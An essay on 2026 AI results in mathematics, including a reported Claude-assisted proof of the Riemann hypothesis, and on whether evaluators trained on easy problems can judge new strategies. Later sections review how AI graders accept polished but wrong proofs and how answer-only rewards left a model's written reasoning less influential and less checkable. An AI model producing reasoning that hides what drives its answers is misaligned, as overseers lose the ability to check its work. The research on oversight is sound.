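Mathematicians had already said that the Riemann hypothesis would need something new, so it is harder for a sceptic to claim afterwards that this problem was easier than it looked than it is with most AI results. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that Terence Tao told an interviewer in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure" it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas.

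Alpöge described the method in a four-page note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. It descends from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. There the task is to show that an equation does not have too many solutions. Stepanov constructed an auxiliary polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3, because both the polynomial and its derivative vanish there. If the auxiliary polynomial has degree d and a zero of multiplicity m at each solution, then

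number of solutions ≤ d / m

A polynomial of degree 1,000 with a tenfold zero at every solution leaves room for at most 100 solutions.

Whole numbers have no derivative, so they have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of *theta lifts*, each of which imitates multiplicity. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another of a different type. Claude suggested making the chain √X lifts long, which is a hundred million lifts for X = 10^16. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", although he also asked what else the length could have been. Gowers's measure would give heavy weight to such a surprising hint.

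The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has since explained the main argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, his account links the distribution of primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be large. A whole number smaller than 1,000 and divisible by 1,000 can only be 0, just as a polynomial with more zeros than its degree can only be the zero polynomial. The new proof seems to apply Stepanov's comparison to whole numbers.

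If this description holds up, the result is another example of carrying tools from one field to another, and it fits Tao's "new connection" better than his "new type of mathematics". The ingredients named so far already existed, but nobody had known how to use them for this purpose.

Specialists have only begun to judge the proof. Keating's first impression was that it is "completely different", in contrast to the familiar ideas in quasi-Riemann. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects other reactions. Fields medalist James Maynard thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Radziwiłł objects that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the code leaves unanswered.

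The length of the code is a poor measure of the number of ideas. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues posted a 76,000-line version, also made with Claude, that was 99.6% shorter than the original.

There may also be a second route to a proof. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, made public an unfinished proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps, and says its approach is completely different from the AI-assisted one, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. If Masullo's approach works, people were already close to a proof, and solving the problem did not require one particular idea that only a machine would try.

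### Alpöge's part and Claude's

By Alpöge's account, he chose the direction. He had in mind a toy version of the problem that combined two different ideas, one of them "already new and shocking", and he guided the work to the right full-sized counterpart. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the work runs from October to 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

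It is unclear from the quoted account whether Alpöge or Claude thought of the new idea in the toy problem, which matters a great deal for the pessimistic argument. If Alpöge did, the model extended a strategy that a person supplied, but if Claude did, the model produced a strategy that probably wasn't in its training data. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computation he used, so outsiders can't settle the question. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a fast horse.

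An earlier attempt suggests that human guidance mattered. In late July, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, asked an unreleased version of Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis. It tried over 600 lines of attack and failed, according to Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*. Sumner encouraged it to have more faith in itself, which did not help. The work then turned to a more realistic goal, and Claude raised the proportion of zeros that provably satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says extensive earlier research by mathematicians made this possible. Youness Lamzouri, an expert at the University of Lorraine, then confirmed the result by a different, more intuitive method and extended it.

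The comparison between July and November is at most suggestive, because the two attempts probably differed in model version and amount of computation as well as in who was using the model.

Credit is uncertain for other results too. In August OpenAI published work by its unreleased model Astra that solved or advanced ten open problems, with Lean certificates for all ten. Liu reports that researchers in the field then said that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. The Lean certificates can't settle such a dispute because they only verify that the proofs are correct.

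### How many problems resisted

The famous successes say little about how often AI succeeds. Tao made this point in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, where he observed that companies announce their successes and not their failures. Several exercises do report how many problems they attempted:

| Exercise | Problems attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, round one | 10 | about 5 by OpenAI's model, 6 by Aletheia |
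| First Proof, round two | 10 | 7 by at least one of four systems |
| Aletheia on Erdős problems | 700 | 4 |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | about 4,000 | 372 groups of results |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | 68 | 2 |

In First Proof, mathematicians offer problems from their current research that they have already solved, with short proofs they have not yet published. Success rates are high partly because every problem therefore has a solution within reach of existing methods. In round two, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves, and thirty referees graded 39 submissions for correctness, novelty and exposition without knowing who had written them.

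Aletheia is a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. It went through 700 Erdős problems listed as open and, by Liu's count, solved four of them (0.6%) on its own. The project dealt with 13 problems in all, but for most of them (8 of the 13) the agent had found an existing solution in the literature. That leaves five rather than four, so the number of new solutions depends slightly on how one counts.

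OpenAI's release of 6 October consists of 722 manuscripts by an internal model. They cover 372 groups of results, which is about 9% of the problems the model attempted. OpenAI had not verified about half of the manuscripts when it released them. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu and colleagues later ran their own checking agent, OSVerify, on 11 of the manuscripts and found mistakes in each. These mistakes do not necessarily make the main results wrong, and 11 manuscripts are too few to tell us much about the rest, but the manuscripts cannot all be counted as proved theorems yet. According to Liu, many of the results would be milestones in their areas if correct.

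Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, took a different approach and surveyed what mathematicians themselves reported. They collected 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026. In 1,712 of these, the researchers said that AI had made a substantive mathematical contribution. The share of such papers rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. The papers contain 717 records of named open problems:

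| Status | Records |
|---|---|
| Solved, conjecture true | 329 |
| Solved, conjecture false | 181 |
| Partly solved | 93 |
| Still open | 103 |
| Unclear | 11 |

The 71% counted as solved is not a success rate, because people rarely write papers about problems on which they made no progress. An AI model assigned the labels based on the researchers' descriptions of their own work, and nobody checked the mathematics. The ratio of proofs to disproofs is more informative. It is almost two to one, so AI did not solve these problems mainly by finding counterexamples, even before allowing for disproofs like that of problem 74.

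Many of these problems were also fairly recent. Of the 329 records that give a date, only 92 concern problems from before 2000. A problem posed in 2019 may have had little attention, in which case its solution is weak evidence of a new strategy.

These figures limit what the successes can show about the first premise. Suppose 9% of important open problems can be solved by combining known ideas in new ways, and the other 91% need new theory. AI would then solve the 9%, specialists would find familiar ideas in the proofs, and the premise would still be true of most problems. The strongest evidence against the premise therefore comes from problems that people had singled out beforehand, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Bloom also chose his 68 problems in advance, and expected that any solution would very probably contain important new ideas. GPT-6 Astra has solved five of them so far, at least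 one with an elementary argument, but 63 remain open.

### What people say remains human

Mathematicians who accept all these results often reply that solving problems was never the main part of their work. Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, writes that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas" is often much harder for him than proving them. He describes his research as a search for the most basic situation that we fail to understand. Jiang and colleagues, including Tao, write that besides proving isolated theorems, research requires work such as choosing questions, developing definitions and conjectures, and connecting results. Liu describes some mathematicians who accept that AI will keep improving but think it is still weak at exposition, building theories and real innovation.

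Every exercise in the table began with a statement that a person had already judged worth proving, which bears on the first premise. A well-chosen question can contain much of the solution, as the unit distance problem showed. A model that can't choose its own questions or definitions might fail on problems where the missing strategy is finding the right statement to prove.

Evidence from late 2026 already weakens parts of this reply, including its seemingly safest example, exposition. When Alpöge asked Claude to write up the Riemann proof, it produced more than 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'". But srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that within about two weeks, Siniša Slijepčević and his colleagues in Zagreb had used their own AI platform to turn the code into a readable article with a clearer logical structure. Two other AI-assisted accounts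 run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. People with relevant expertise directed this work, and independent reviewers have not yet read the two long accounts in full.

The survey by Jin and colleagues found 146 papers whose researchers credit AI with help in formulating problems, about 9% of the papers with substantive AI use. In comparison, 72% credit it with help in constructing proofs. Models may be worse at formulating problems, but people may also be more willing to delegate a proof than to let a machine choose their topic.

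Liu describes a case in which an agent called Pharos created a framework to unify two problems. This is one of the few candidates for theory building, but Liu helped to build Pharos, and a framework for two problems is still far from a theory that reorganises a field. The Riemann proof might eventually lead to such a theory. In late November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a further family of zeta functions, taking three outside theorems as given. An extension so soon after the original suggests that the method is not specific to one problem.

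### Why this is not a measurement of easy-to-hard transfer

An overseer can't learn from these results how far a model can go after training only on easy problems, because the training data are secret, as they are for the benchmark scores. A developer with access to Lean can reward proofs of any difficulty, so developers may have trained the models on research-level theorems that people had already proved. If so, the models' success on open problems is transfer from hard problems to other hard problems. The open problems had no worked solutions, but the training may have included many worked solutions to problems of similar difficulty.

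The model is also only part of the system. Liu compares several models with and without a harness. GPT-6 Astra alone could not find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in algebraic geometry, even with expert guidance. The same model found one in 20 hours without guidance inside Pharos, a harness that splits the work among many agents. On a number theory problem, the model needed many rounds of human help without a harness but none inside a simpler one called Rethlas. Liu selected these cases to illustrate the systems, so they don't show how often a harness makes the difference.

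A model can also get a strategy after training, by looking it up. Rethlas, for example, can search 8.5 million mathematical statements from published papers and textbooks. Its designers block the search in every other round so that the model also has to reason without it. If a solution depends on a technique that the system looked up, the model has to recognise that the technique is useful, but it need not have learned it in training.

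Some evidence indicates that such aids are not always important. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agents a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers and a harness with several helper features, but in another benchmark, on conjectures about integer sequences, neither addition had improved on a basic agent. This suggests that much of the ability lies in the model itself, at least on problems of that type, but it doesn't show what kind of training produced that ability.

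A direct test would take a model rewarded only on problems below some level of difficulty and count how many problems above that level it solves without human guidance. The OMEGA and Manufactoria experiments are closer to this design, but they use small models and artificial problems. The results on open problems involve the strongest models and problems that matter, but nobody outside the companies can tell which of those problems were harder than the training problems.

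## Can an evaluator trained on easy problems judge an unfamiliar strategy?

The pessimist's third premise was that evaluators trained on familiar strategies cannot judge unfamiliar ones. This hardly matters in Go or Lean, where fixed rules determine who won or whether a proof is valid. But most of the work overseers want from AI has no automatic verifier, so a trained model or a person has to judge it, even when the solution is unlike anything in the training data.

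### What an evaluator might learn

Judging may transfer better than solving because checking a step often doesn't depend on the plan behind it. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of a maze. A model trained to solve small mazes may fail on a large one, but a model that checks paths only has to confirm that each move is legal, and that test is the same at any size. Similarly, a reader who would never have found the substitution that solved the quintic can still check that the terms cancel.

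However, training does not guarantee that an evaluator learns this kind of checking. Suppose every correct solution to its counting problems splits into cases, and every wrong one leaves a case out. Checking that the list of cases is complete would then score as well in training as testing whether each step follows. An evaluator that learned only to check for completeness might reject the solution that starts with all 3^n words and subtracts three, much as commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. It might also accept a complete list of cases that contains a wrong count.

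The theory has a similar gap. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that, if the number of possible reasoning steps is finite, an evaluator can learn never to accept faulty reasoning while accepting a reference reasoner's correct solutions to most problems. The guarantee applies to new problems from the same source as the training problems, and the only correct solutions it covers are the reference reasoner's. An evaluator could therefore meet the guarantee and still reject every correct solution of another kind.

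### An easy-trained evaluator on hard contest problems

The best-known evidence for the hopeful view comes from a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, who split the MATH problems into easy and hard levels. They trained *reward models*, evaluators that give a numerical score, on the easy levels only. Some scored each step of a solution, some scored the whole solution, and some did both. The solvers were Llemma mathematics models with 7 or 34 billion parameters, also trained only on solutions to easy problems.

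Sun and colleagues first used the evaluators to choose among many attempts at a problem. In their preferred method, weighted voting, each attempt adds its score to the total for its final answer. If three attempts with scores of 0.2 give the answer 12 and one with a score of 0.9 gives 15, an ordinary majority vote picks 12 and the weighted vote picks 15. With weighted voting over 1,024 attempts per problem, the larger model solved 52.5% of the 500 test problems. The best ordinary vote, with 256 attempts, reached 46.0%. The advantage of weighted voting was greater on the hard levels than on the easy ones.

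The evaluators also helped in programming. An evaluator trained on introductory problems picked a correct program from 16 candidates for 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 3.3% when only one program was generated. At least one of the 16 candidates was correct for 18.3% of these problems, so the evaluator still missed many.

They then used the evaluators as a source of reward, so that the 7-billion-parameter solver could practise on hard questions without an answer key. These are the results with one of their two sets of training solutions:

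| Training | Easy test problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy questions, using their answers | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Or on all questions, using easy answers and the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Or on all questions, using all the answers | 50.8% | 13.4% |

The model trained with the evaluator scored 34.0% overall, up from 28.8%, but nearly all of the gain was on easy problems. Of the 262 hard problems in the test, the model solved 39 after imitation, 40 after practice on easy questions, and 42 after practice on all questions with the evaluator. With the other set of training solutions, the figures were 32, 37 and 39. So the evaluator and the hard questions together added two solved problems in each case.

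The model that practised with the true answers to the hard questions solved only 35 hard problems, so lacking those answers did not hurt performance here. However, the result depended on the training algorithm. With another algorithm, adding hard questions marked only by the evaluator reduced the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28.

The larger limitation for the third premise is that the hard levels of MATH mostly require more difficult applications of school methods. They cover the same topics as the easy levels, and a solution to a level 5 problem usually consists of kinds of steps that the evaluator has already seen. The study is good evidence that evaluators can transfer to more difficult problems of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about whether they can transfer to problems that require new strategies.

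### Rare correct answers

Weighted voting also tends to miss correct answers that appear in only one or two attempts, as may happen when a problem needs a strategy the solver rarely uses. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 16 attempts at each of 441 geometry problems, most of which a specialised solver had failed to solve. The weighted vote chose the right answer 76% of the time when three or more attempts were correct, 14% when two were, and 5% when only one was.

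Choosing the attempt with the highest score worked better than the vote for the rarest correct answers. When only one attempt was correct, this method picked it 15% of the time, compared with an expected 6% for random choice. The evaluator could therefore recognise some lone correct answers, but the vote then rejected most of them in favour of more common wrong ones. A rare correct answer may come from the only attempt without a slip rather than from an unfamiliar strategy, but an unfamiliar strategy would face the same obstacle.

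They also compared evaluators trained with and without hard problems, using a separate set of 184 hard problems. An ordinary majority vote scored 42.9%. An evaluator trained on easy and medium problems raised this to 46.2%, and adding hard problems to its training raised it to 53.4%. By the measure Hase and colleagues used for solvers, training without hard problems recovered about 31% of the full gain over majority voting. The evaluator trained without hard problems added almost as much on hard problems (3.3 points) as on easy and medium ones (3.6 points), although there was more room for improvement on the hard ones. The result for this evaluator comes from a single training run.

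These evaluators learned from labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right. Such labels are a poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound, so evaluators trained on them learn to approve a great deal of bad reasoning. Yue and Qu asked GPT-5.4 to check the reasoning behind correct answers to 195 problems, without telling it which answers were correct. It judged the reasoning sound in 12 cases. Human reviewers examined 20 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them.

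### Polished errors and untidy proofs

Graders of full proofs more often accept bad solutions than reject good ones, which is not the mistake the pessimist predicts. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models had written to recent Olympiad-level problems, then asked 29 evaluators to judge the same solutions. The main score is the harmonic mean of an evaluator's accuracy on correct and incorrect material. An evaluator that recognises 95% of correct steps but only 10% of incorrect ones scores 18, whereas random guessing scores 50.

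A 72-billion-parameter reward model from Alibaba scored 37.3 at finding the first error on the new benchmark, down from 78.3 on an older one that included many easier problems. The weaker evaluators in the study failed because they marked nearly every step correct. The best evaluator, GPT-5, scored 85.8 on individual steps. The evaluators ranked roughly in order of how well they solve such problems themselves, which suggests that an evaluator may need some ability to solve hard problems before it can judge them.

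Encouragingly, Pandit and colleagues found that three leading models judged steps in their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps. But this is a low bar, since a judge that accepted every step would agree with the mathematicians exactly as often as the steps were correct.

One of their examples shows how an error can escape a check of individual steps. For the 2024 Olympiad problem about ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a proof by cases that covered one type of α and ignored another. An open model with 36 billion parameters approved it. Checking the case Claude wrote doesn't reveal that another is missing, so the evaluator has to understand what the whole proof must cover.

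Errors are harder to catch in a well-presented solution. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a model grader with no reference solution or marking scheme overscored poor proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a 0-to-7 scale. Of the 20 largest disagreements the researchers inspected, 16 involved well-presented proofs with fundamental errors. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) cites earlier work in which longer texts received higher reward scores.

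Asking a grader to score the same proof again often doesn't help. In a case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a person gave a proof 5 points and a model gave it the full 7 in all 16 attempts. In one attempt, the model identified the error but dismissed it as a minor typo. Voting removes random mistakes, but here the grader made the same mistake every time.

There is also some evidence that graders sometimes mark down correct but unusual work. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, with teaching assistants on 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem. The model sometimes gave a lower mark when a student's approach differed greatly from the instructor's solution, which was in its prompt. They do not report how often. By contrast, *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level mathematics, instructed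 its human graders to give full credit for a complete proof by any method.

Graders can also mark work down for being untidy. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* sometimes gave almost no credit to a correct proof because the solver had first tried something that failed. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) suggests that chaotic presentation similarly lowered model graders' marks on Olympiad solutions. A solver may well take false turns before finding an unfamiliar strategy, so this could penalise new strategies even if the grader isn't biased against the strategies themselves.

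Reference solutions are a common remedy, but they help least with new strategies, where the third premise matters most. *RefGrader* (2025) notes that a model struggles to give fair partial credit when it can't solve the problem by the approach it is grading, even if it can solve it another way. Giving the grader several different reference solutions improved its grading substantially, but no reference exists for a strategy that nobody has used.

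None of these studies isolates the effect of an unfamiliar strategy. A direct test would train an evaluator on solutions that use one strategy, then show it correct and faulty solutions that use another, with the same length, style and difficulty. For the word-counting problem, the evaluator might train only on solutions that split into cases, then have to distinguish the correct subtraction argument, which gives 3^n − 3, from one that subtracts the wrong words. Without such a test, we can't say how much of an evaluator's error comes from the strategy rather than the presentation.

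### Looking for a specific error

A better design can avoid some of these problems. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, an agent that splits a referee's work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer divides a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and lists possible errors in each, while still seeing the whole proof. The validator takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects a proof only if the validator confirms a serious error.

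This suits unfamiliar strategies because the proof doesn't have to resemble a familiar one. A validator can check a claim such as "this step divides by a quantity that can be zero" in any argument. Liu, who helped build OSVerify, adds that language models can often correct an error they couldn't find on their own once someone tells them where it is.

Nie and colleagues measure how much expert time such a filter saves. Let p be the share of solutions that are valid, let FNR be the share of valid solutions that the filter wrongly rejects, and let TNR be the share of invalid ones that it rightly rejects. For each valid solution that gets through, experts must read

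1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

solutions. On research-level problems from First Proof, with FNR held to 5%, repeated voting by an open OpenAI model rejected 35.9% of invalid proofs and OSVerify with the same model rejected 58.0%. If one solution in a hundred is valid, experts would read about 68 solutions per valid one with voting and 45 with OSVerify.

They also trained the validator on competition proofs, so this is a small test of whether an evaluator transfers from easy to hard problems. On problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, the rejection rate rose from 70.4% to 89.6%. On the research problems, which the validator was not trained on, it rose only from 58.0% to 62.3%, a gain of two or three of the 59 invalid proofs. Weak transfer could explain the small gain, but so could the proposer's lack of extra training, since the validator can confirm only the errors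 that the proposer finds.

Nie and colleagues used valid solutions from the test set to choose a threshold that limits the filter to rejecting 5% of valid solutions. An overseer could use a sample of earlier valid solutions instead, but if a new strategy makes valid proofs look more suspicious, the filter could reject far more than 5% of them.

With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other reviewers missed. One was in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than fifty years. Human reviewers had missed the error, as had Claude and GPT models in twelve rounds of review. OSVerify found it and suggested repairs for the three places it affected. In another case that Liu describes, OSVerify found a serious error in an AI-assisted manuscript. After the repair, three further AI reviews found nothing, but OSVerify then found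 a second error that broke the proof.

OSVerify's builders chose these cases, and Liu is also one of the mathematicians behind the Manin proof. The cases show that twelve reviews can all miss a real error, but they don't show how many errors OSVerify misses. It has also accepted new proofs of three open conjectures, and experts later confirmed those proofs, so it doesn't reject all original work.

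### When the answer key is wrong

Human experts can wrongly reject a correct answer too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems whose answers a program could compare with the experts' own. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several. When the experts rechecked these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been right in all of those cases. Its final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50.

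Using the original answers as rewards would have penalised correct physics in training. The mistakes came to light because the problems had definite answers, so someone could redo the calculation and settle the disagreement. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result, so the experts did not have to judge an unfamiliar strategy, which would have made disagreements harder to settle. Rechecking only the answers on which the expert and the model disagree also misses any error they share.

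### Reasoning that gives a judge nothing to check

An evaluator can judge a strategy step by step only if the solver writes down steps that matter. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on final answers produces such steps. They measured two properties of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's written reasoning before and after reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise.

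They tested whether the model used its reasoning by cutting the text off at successive points and checking how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the probability stops changing after a few words, the rest of the reasoning has no influence on the answer. They then tested whether an outsider could follow the reasoning by deleting the answer from it and asking another model to work it out, once with the question and once without. If the two results differ, the reasoning leaves out something that matters.

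The reasoning's influence on the answer fell in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less complete in 17. On one matrix manipulation task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. For tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Apparently the model didn't need the written steps, so rewarding the answer did nothing to maintain them. Training on problems too hard to solve without writing anything down might preserve them better.

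Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. The first was to train the model on a small number of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The second was to add rewards for the two properties, which improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy. An overseer can therefore train a model to give checkable reasoning, but should not expect it to result from rewarding correct answers alone.

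### What transfer would have to deliver

When an exact verifier can check solutions, easy-to-hard transfer only has to produce them. The Lean proofs and self-taught game players strongly support the hopeful view in these cases. The main remaining doubt is whether people have correctly specified what the verifier should check.

When no exact verifier exists but people can split the work into checkable steps, as with an ordinary mathematical proof, the evaluator's skill must also transfer. The evaluator has to judge steps in an unfamiliar plan and notice what the plan leaves out. New strategies may contain familiar kinds of mistakes, such as a missing case or a misapplied theorem, which would make this easier, and OSVerify's successes support this view. But an evaluator's errors can also accumulate over many steps, as a solver's do. If it wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, a correct proof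 of 100 steps has only about a 37% chance of passing. Making the evaluator more lenient reduces these false objections but lets through more of the errors that look convincing. The assistant's million lines of code are a difficult case because each function can be correct while the program as a whole is unsafe.

Long-term plans and policy advice often allow neither kind of check. People can verify some of the facts and calculations in, say, a twenty-year plan for regulating a new technology, but the plan's value depends on how its parts work together and on events that have not happened yet. An evaluator trained on easy problems would have to learn good judgement from them, including a sense of which goals and risks matter, and apply it to the plan.

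People develop such judgement from smaller decisions whose results they see, and a model can learn from far more of them. It could practise on short-term forecasts and historical decisions, then apply what it learned to longer plans. But the standards for judging a plan may change along with the strategy. Chandra and colleagues describe a mild version of this problem in physics, where researchers largely share a sense of which problems are interesting but have no rule for it. They report, from experience rather than measurement, that agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that people find dull. An evaluator that learned its taste from past research might similarly undervalue a promising new direction.

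Feedback is also much poorer than in Go, where a program can learn from the results of millions of games. A government sees the results of only the policy it adopts, mixed with the effects of everything else that happens in those years. An experimenter could ask a model trained only on older texts to rank the options in a past decision, then compare its ranking with what happened. But only the chosen option has known results, and an unconventional plan is usually among those that nobody tried.
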